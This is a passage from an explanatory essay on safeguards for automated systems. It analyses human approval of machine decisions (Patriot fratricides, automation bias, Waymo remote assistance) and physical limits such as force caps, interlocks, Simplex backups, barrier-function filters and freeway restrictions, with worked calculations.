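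## Asking a person to confirm

A person who must approve a shot or answer a robotaxi's question can also help confirm what the machine perceived. As with a second sensor, their approval adds evidence only if they are more likely to approve a correct decision than a mistaken one. The radar in the earlier example flagged 95 hostile tracks and 198 harmless ones. If an officer looks at the same display and rejects one flag in ten at random, about 86 hostile and 178 harmless tracks remain, and an approved track still has only a 32% chance of being hostile. If the officer has better information and rejects 80% of the harmless tracks and 5% of the hostile ones, the chance rises to about 70%.

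To do that, the officer needs:

- time to examine the evidence before the decision takes effect
- information that the machine lacks, such as a flight schedule or a pilot's voice on the radio
- the skill to recognise the machine's mistakes, which takes practice on cases where it is wrong
- real power to refuse, meaning a control that stops the action and superiors who accept a refusal

A person asked to confirm the use of force needs expertise, time, authority and accurate information, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with two seconds to decide is little better than a novice. The crew of the USS Gettysburg had the authority to hold fire, but they didn't know that their identification equipment was failing.

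### If nobody responds

People are in the loop if a system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if they watch a system that acts unless they stop it. In Hawley's account of Patriot, operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode, so the battery holds fire if they do nothing. In automatic mode they are on the loop, and the battery fires unless they stop it.

Suppose an operator is distracted or overloaded and fails to respond in time to 30% of targets. With that operator in the loop, the battery lets 30% of real missiles through unopposed, while with the operator on the loop, it fires on at least 30% of the friendly aircraft it has mistaken for missiles. Which arrangement is safer depends on which error does more harm and on how much time there is. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for people to control directly, whereas with an aircraft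 there is often time to ask a person.

Supervising on the loop is also harder than being in the loop, because the person has to notice that something is wrong without being prompted by a question. The operator in the Tempe crash was on the loop and was looking down.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where the software has many more chances to confuse one object with another. Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed that instruction after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

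During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, almost everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. American Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nine of their 11 engagements (82%) were correct. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but 82% is well below the 98% threshold in the earlier example.

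The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning from Iraq in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them.

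The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile heading straight towards them and had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend-or-foe query, got no answer and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet and killed both men on board. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew had little information beyond what was on their screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. The cockpit may not have displayed the fault, which would have left the Tornado's crew with no reason to follow the procedure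 for aircraft without IFF. FlightGlobal reports that the Patriot operators were also newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

The British inquiry found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at identifying false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that operational tests had already revealed problems with misclassified tracks, but that the training courses never included this knowledge. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing conceded that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

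### Why the second look failed

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot died.

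While the launchers were on standby, the battery would hold fire if nobody acted. Returning them to ready made it fire by default again, so a single command both prepared the launchers and approved the shot. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A separate command to fire would have prevented the mistake, and a prominent display of the current mode might have.

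The second look also gave the director a chance to think about the track but no new evidence, such as another radar's view of it. Even a director who understood the controls perfectly might have believed the false track and fired. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar planes were too weak to provide a shared picture of the sky.

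An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. That made another wrongful shot much less likely. It also left Patriot largely unable to fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, but luckily no more missiles came.

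The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees about the training but is sceptical of supervision as a safeguard. People are poor at watching a complex system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

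### Lapses of attention and automation bias

Psychologists have studied this kind of boredom since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand move in steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Anyone supervising a good machine is also looking for something rare, because the machine seldom makes mistakes.

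Automation bias is a tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. People may overlook a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow advice that other evidence contradicts. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students on a simulated flight task. Those who had only the instruments responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. Those who also had a generally reliable warning aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events when the aid gave no warning.

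*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more.

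In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often (14% against 23% in the paper's tables, 6.5% against 11.6% in its text). They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the source was described as extensively tested, but whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people rely on AI appropriately.

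That may be right, but the groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the others 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the cadets' greater skill may explain the difference between the groups. The description of the testing was also misleading, because the researchers chose correct and incorrect advice at random for both the sources described as well tested and those described as poorly tested. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told about the system, as did the Patriot crews, whom the Army had told to trust theirs.

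### When a person's review helps

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches and he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The alarm was later traced to sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had several minutes to decide, knowledge that wasn't built into the software, an independent sensor and the authority to report a false alarm.

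Stronger evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues tested having an AI model classify the scans it was confident about and leave the rest to a radiologist. On scans from outside its training sites, the model alone found 84.6% of cancers and was less accurate than the average radiologist. The combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than radiologists alone, with fewer false alarms, and the AI handled 63% of the scans. But the study simulated this arrangement using decisions radiologists had already made without seeing the AI's results, so automation bias could not affect them. The robot planner KnowNo also did better when it could ask for help.

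Human review doesn't always help. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. This suggests choosing carefully what to ask the person. If software reads radar tracks more accurately than an officer, asking the officer to read the same track will probably make the decision worse. Asking whether any friendly flights are due would be more useful, because the officer can find that out from someone else.

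### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless cars and trucks send questions to people in distant offices, who usually offer advice and don't drive. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The powers of the assistants differ:

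| Company | What a remote assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes outside its normal limits |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give guidance, or drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph |

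All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a specialised team handles collisions and other emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, for example, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

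Waymo's letter to Markey says assistants answer within seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. It also says the car can reject advice and will refuse an unsafe path. That protects against an assistant who suggests a path that would hit a cyclist the car has detected. It offers less protection when the car asks about something its software can't resolve, because the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

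On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars after similar incidents.

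In this case, asking a person turned a safe decision into an unsafe one. The car could instead have treated the answer as evidence. Suppose its software put the probability of active signals at 70%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. One "no" would lower the probability to about 4.5%, which is still above the 1% at which the car in the earlier example brakes for a pedestrian. The car should therefore stay where it is and ask a second assistant, who doesn't know what the first one said. A second "no" would lower the probability to about 0.1%, unless the same poor image misled both people. Asking the second assistant would keep the car waiting a few seconds longer.

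### The San Francisco power cut

One assistant for every 43 cars is enough only if few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The assistants fell behind, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

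The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports in its account of a March 2026 public hearing that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised, but declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for each car.

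A simple calculation shows why the timing of requests matters so much. Suppose that 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, so that together they can handle 140 a minute, and that cars send 1,400 requests:

| | Spread over an hour | Within two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 23 | 700 |
| Average wait for an assistant | Almost none | 4 minutes |
| Longest wait | Almost none | 8 minutes |
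| Assistants needed to keep waits under 30 seconds | About 20 | 280 |

An average of only 12 assistants are busy when the requests are spread out. If all 1,400 requests arrive within two minutes, the assistants handle 280 in that time and need eight more minutes to clear the rest. Real delays could be longer, because stationary cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

A company that planned its staffing from the hourly average would not expect such a surge. If the cars sent requests independently of one another, about 47 requests would arrive in a typical two minutes, and even 80 would be extremely unusual. But a power cut makes many cars unsure for the same reason, like the interference that triggers several radars at once.

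Keeping 280 assistants on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, preventing four requests in five would leave 280 requests, the number that 70 assistants can handle in two minutes. This seems reasonable for a familiar situation with a simple rule, although it removes a human check from most of those crossings. A smaller change would be to let one assistant confirm that the power is out in a district and send that answer to every car there, but a mistake would then affect all of them.

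Air defence crews face the same problem when many missiles arrive at once. Despite the criticisms of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation, because people could not approve each shot fast enough.

### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

The best argument for human approval is that a person with outside information can sometimes catch an error the machine hasn't detected, as Petrov did. Approval also makes someone answerable for the decision, which matters to many people who want the law to require human control.

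Critics reply that approval easily becomes a formality. Hawley writes that the US military has long required "positive human control" of its air defences without clearly defining it, and that officials consider little more than "a warm body" at the console enough to meet the requirement. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Faster systems increase the pressure on the people asked to confirm targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven targeting software and about 20 people to perform comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group would be responsible for about 100 times as many.

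Better machines can also make a reviewer less useful. Suppose a machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an alert reviewer catches 8 of them. The machine is then improved to make only one mistake in 1,000, but the reviewer, who now almost never sees a mistake, catches only 20% of them. The improvement is still worthwhile, because the final error rate falls from 2 in 1,000 to 0.8. But the reviewer now prevents only 0.2 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, down from 8. An organisation that still assumed the reviewer caught 80% of mistakes would expect a final error rate of 0.2 in 1,000, a quarter of the true rate.

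Making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer can keep their judgement independent. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective versions least. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly concluded that designs that make people verify the output independently work best, while some explanations can increase misplaced trust. A Patriot screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A crew that first saw only a track's height, speed and heading would have to form its own view, though a minute may be too short to do this for many tracks.

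Supervisors can also plant mistakes for reviewers to find. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. Nobody should plant false targets on the screen of a battery that is ready to fire, but crews can practise on them in a simulator. Hawley's 2007 report recounts that the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

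Records of past decisions can show when approval has become automatic. If a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer has approved 100 in a row, the chance that the machine was right in all 100 is about 0.6%, so the reviewer has almost certainly approved some mistakes. The reviewer may need more time, better information or fewer cases.

None of these designs helps when there is too little time for a person to examine the evidence. In that case, it is more honest to classify the weapon or vehicle as autonomous and require it to meet the safety standard without counting the person as a safeguard.

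## Blocking or limiting the physical action

The safeguards described so far check whether a machine has perceived the scene correctly. An action gate limits the movement itself, so it can help even when the perception hasn't been verified. For example, using a motor too weak to break a bone prevents that injury even if the camera software is wrong.

Gates differ mainly in how much they need to know:

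| Gate | What it needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on force or speed | The machine's own speed or motor current | An arm that never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second |
| Fixed limit on place or time | The machine's own position, a map and a clock | A robotaxi that stays off freeways |
| Interlock | Whether one required condition holds | A robot that has power only while its fence gate is shut |
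| Safety filter | Where the relevant objects are, how they are moving and what the proposed action would lead to | A car that brakes when the gap ahead becomes too short |

Gates near the top of the table remain effective under more misperceptions, but they also block more useful work because they apply even when no limit is needed. An arm with a fixed speed limit moves as slowly in an empty room as it does next to a person. A gate can also block an action that is needed for safety. Uber's action suppression in Tempe, for example, was an action gate that delayed braking.

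### Limits on force and speed

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, offers two main ways for people to work beside a moving robot without a fence. The robot can detect people and keep its distance, or it can be too slow and weak to injure them. The 2025 edition took much of this from guidance that ISO published separately in 2016.

Robots that are slow and weak enough don't need to perceive people to be safe around them. The 2016 guidance based its force limits partly on a German study in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. For the chest, the guidance allows up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, if the robot traps a person, and twice that for a brief impact from which the person can recoil.

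Engineers can convert the impact limit into a speed limit. They treat the chest as a spring, so that the energy of the collision, ½*mv*², equals the energy stored in the spring, *F*²/(2*k*). The peak force is then

*F* = *v* × √(*mk*),

where *v* is the speed, *k* is the stiffness of the chest and *m* combines the effective masses of the robot and the person. The guidance uses 25,000 newtons per metre for *k* and 40 kilograms for the person. If the arm's effective mass is 10 kilograms, *m* is (10 × 40)/(10 + 40), or 8 kilograms, and the impact stays within 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.63 metres per second. At 1.5 metres per second, the force would be 671 newtons.

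Slowing an arm from 1.5 to 0.63 metres per second makes each movement take about 2.4 times as long, which many factories would not accept. The limit on trapping force can rule out some jobs. If a gripper holds a box by squeezing its sides, and the friction coefficient is 0.5, it must press with a force equal to the box's weight. A 15-kilogram box therefore needs about 147 newtons, which is over the limit for the chest. The limits also assume a blunt surface, so they offer little protection if the arm is holding a knife.

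### The South Korean packing-plant death

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, crushed a man to death against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working. The next day The Korea Times (2023), citing the news agency Yonhap, reported that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and mistaken him for a box.

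A day later, police gave a different account. The robot used sensors to detect boxes, and security video showed the man approaching while carrying one, which probably triggered the robot. In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim quotes an unnamed police official who said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault.

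If the later account is right, the robot correctly detected a box and tried to pick it up. Neither a perfect box detector nor better confidence estimates would have prevented this, since the software only had to determine whether a box was present.

An interlock could have prevented the death. Robots of this kind normally work inside a fence, and opening the gate trips a switch that stops them. For inspections that require power, ISO 10218 provides a manual mode with a top speed of 0.25 metres per second. In this mode, the robot moves only while a person holds a switch in its middle position, and it stops if the person lets go or squeezes it hard in panic. A worker carrying a box in both hands couldn't have held that switch.

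Interlocks need very little perception, but they work only if people don't bypass them. People have the most reason to bypass them during maintenance, when they want to watch the machine run. Kim also reports that in March 2023 a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan seriously injured a worker who was examining it.

### A trusted backup behind an untrusted controller

A fence doesn't suit a machine that has to work among people, and its control software may be too complicated for anyone to prove safe. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such software anyway by putting simpler, proven software behind it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, Simplex, in the 1990s. It has four parts:

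- An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, does the normal work.
- A monitor tracks how close the machine is to danger.
- A trusted backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A switching rule hands control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

If a robot arm moving towards a person at 1.5 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5²/(2 × 5), or 0.225 metres, to stop. A reaction time of 0.1 seconds adds 0.15 metres, and a possible error of 0.2 metres in the person's position brings the total to 0.575 metres.

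The monitor checks ten times a second, and the arm moves 0.15 metres between checks. The untrusted controller can stay in control at a measured distance of 0.80 metres, because the arm will still be 0.65 metres away at the next check. The backup has to take over at 0.65 metres, because waiting for another check would leave only 0.50 metres. The arm then stops at a measured distance of 0.275 metres, which is at least 0.075 metres from the person's true position.

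The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the F-16 since 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up. Its designers ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to act. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. Its task is easier than most robots' because the terrain doesn't move and the system doesn't have to recognise anything.

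A monitor that relies on the same list of objects as the untrusted controller will also miss anything left off that list. In Tempe, the Volvo had its own emergency braking system with a separate camera and radar, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path for the investigators. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A simpler system with its own sensors would probably have saved her life, even though Uber's software was far more capable.

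### Safety filters

A Simplex switch gives full control to one controller or the other. A safety filter can instead make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe, such as slowing an arm slightly while it continues its task. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, which Aaron Ames and colleagues turned into a practical filter in 2014.

A barrier function *h* measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the arm, with speed *v* and measured distance *d*, it could be

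*h* = *d* − 0.2 − 0.1*v* − *v*²/10,

which is the measured distance minus the three allowances above. The filter permits a movement only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. If *h* starts positive, it can fall no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero, so the arm never crosses the boundary.

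If the person is standing still and *a* is the arm's acceleration, *h* changes at a rate of −*v* − (0.1 + 0.2*v*)*a*. With γ set to 4 per second, the filter's condition becomes

*a* ≤ (4*h* − *v*)/(0.1 + 0.2*v*).

For an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second, the limits are:

| Measured distance | Margin *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 0.625 m | Speeding up by at most 2.5 m/s² |
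| 0.95 m | 0.375 m | Keeping the same speed |
| 0.80 m | 0.225 m | Only slowing down, by at least 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.575 m | 0 | Only slowing down, by at least 3.75 m/s² |

If the controller commands constant speed at 0.80 metres, the filter replaces that with the closest command it allows, which is braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. The required braking never exceeds the arm's maximum of 5 metres per second squared. The guarantee depends on this limit, because otherwise the filter could require a stop that the arm couldn't make.

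Because people also move, the separation rule in ISO 10218 adds the distance a person could walk before the arm stops, usually assuming a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, so the person could cover 0.64 metres, and the required distance grows to about 1.2 metres. The rule adds more if a hand could reach past the sensor before being detected.

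All of this depends on the person being in the data. Suppose somebody is standing 0.4 metres from the arm, but the camera software misses them and reports a wall 3 metres away as the nearest object. The true margin is −0.175 metres, but the filter computes +2.425 metres and would let the arm speed up. The mathematical guarantee still holds for the wall but doesn't cover the person.

For the same arm, three of the gates compare as follows:

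| Gate | Speed with nobody near | If the camera detects a person | If the camera misses a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed limit | 0.63 m/s | Any impact is within the force limit | Any impact is within the force limit |
| Fence interlock | 1.5 m/s | Arm stops when the gate opens | Arm stops when the gate opens |
| Safety filter | 1.5 m/s | Arm slows and stops in time | Impact at up to 1.5 m/s, or 671 newtons |

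If people approach the arm 20 times a working day and the camera misses one approach in 1,000, the filter will miss someone about once every 50 working days. A factory that wants the higher speed could add a laser scanner that stops the arm when anything enters a marked zone. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from trolleys, so it can't mistake a person for a trolley, but it will also stop the arm for trolleys.

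### Safe distances for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed it in 2017. It defines when a situation is dangerous and how a car must then respond. A car that follows another must keep a gap of at least

*v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*B*).

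Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at up to *B*.

If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres. If the gap gets any shorter, the rear car must brake.

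An error in the estimated speed of the front car is enough to make the rule fail. If that car has stopped but the software still estimates its speed at 25 metres per second, the filter accepts a gap of 41 metres when about 80 are needed. Under the same worst-case assumptions, the rear car would hit it at about 71 km/h.

RSS accounts for areas that the car has identified as hidden from its sensors. Where a parked van blocks the view, for example, the car must allow for a pedestrian stepping out from behind it at a plausible speed, and slow down accordingly. This precaution doesn't cover a pedestrian in plain view whom the software has missed.

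### Filters that allow for doubt

Filters can account for known uncertainty by requiring a movement to be safe for every position consistent with the measurements. The arm's barrier function does this by allowing for 0.2 metres of position error. If a dirty lens increased the possible error to 0.5 metres, the highest safe speed at a measured distance of 0.8 metres would fall from 2.0 to 1.3 metres per second. In 2021 Ryan Cosner and colleagues tested this type of filter on a real Segway (a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle) that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

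Position error is a fairly tame form of doubt, because engineers can measure it in advance. A robot may also face a situation that its software has never learned to predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter for this case. It works from compressed camera images, so nobody has to write down a formula for distance or any other hazard:

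1. The robot's controller proposes a movement.
2. Several learned models predict what the movement would lead to. If they disagree by more than a set threshold, the filter rejects the movement.
3. Another network estimates how safe the predicted situation would be if the robot then did its best to avoid failure. If that value is too low, the filter also rejects the movement.
4. The filter replaces a rejected movement with the safest one it can find.

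Suppose the threshold for disagreement is 0.3 and the minimum safety value is 0.1. The filter accepts a movement with a disagreement of 0.1 and a safety value of 0.4. It rejects a movement with a disagreement of 0.5, even if the predicted outcome looks just as safe.

During training, the filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures, so it also learns to avoid movements that lead towards them. It can therefore intervene several steps early, while the robot still has familiar options. The researchers tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, where it detected potential hazards ahead of time and steered the arm back to familiar movements. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy had already shown that a filter working from camera images could keep a real arm from spilling an open bag, a hazard that is hard to express as a distance.

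Like the ensembles described earlier, the models can agree and all be wrong. If the compressed image contains no trace of a person's hand, they may confidently predict that the arm will move through empty space. The replacement movement comes from the same learned models, so it is least reliable when it is needed. The filter also rejects unfamiliar but harmless actions along with dangerous ones, which is acceptable for a robot that can pause but less so for a car in traffic. Because of these weaknesses, such a filter is better used alongside a fixed force limit than in place of one.

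### Keeping cars off freeways

A car needs little perception to obey limits on where it may drive. A robotaxi can tell from its map and position that a road is a freeway, even if it can't recognise the cones that close a lane. Waymo has resorted to this kind of limit several times.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed with NHTSA in 2026, describes 13 cases in which the company's cars entered freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones. Waymo attributed the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on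 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo says it has stopped freeway service nationwide |
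| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall notice on the three incidents that followed the November update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned Waymo from the state's freeways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company also withdrew from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not cover. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed lanes.

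The first of the two recalls described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) concerns cars driving into closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo is still working on a permanent fix and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. This keeps them out of closed freeway lanes however badly they perceive cones, but it also ends every freeway trip that would have gone well. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that held on freeways too, sending passengers back to human drivers would increase their risk of a serious crash. But the figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a road crew working in a lane that they believe is closed.

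Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. It has given no timetable. Counting incidents will produce this proof slowly, because incidents come in clusters. The 13 cases in the spring happened on three days, when several cars with the same software met the same closures. By the arithmetic given earlier, ruling out a failure rate of one closure in 100 would take about 300 different closures without a failure, and sending ten cars through the same closure would count as little more than one test. Waymo can gather this evidence without passengers, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

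A narrower limit would keep cars away only from places with a known problem. Waymo already does this for planned construction, but a map can't show a closure that nobody has reported. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's new rules let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. The car then doesn't need to recognise a fire or a police cordon, but someone has to send the message about the zone in time.

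Limits on a vehicle's operation can also depend on the weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to drive through. The fault in such a case would be in the response, since the car would have perceived the flooding correctly. While working on a fix, Waymo tightened the limits on the weather in which its cars could operate and updated their maps, according to NHTSA.

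### Police signals and school buses

The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

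An officer's order to stop still applies when a passing lorry blocks a self-driving car's view of the officer. Engineers can keep the car stopped with a latching interlock, which stays engaged until it receives a definite signal to release. The car would move again only after detecting that the officer had waved it on or left.

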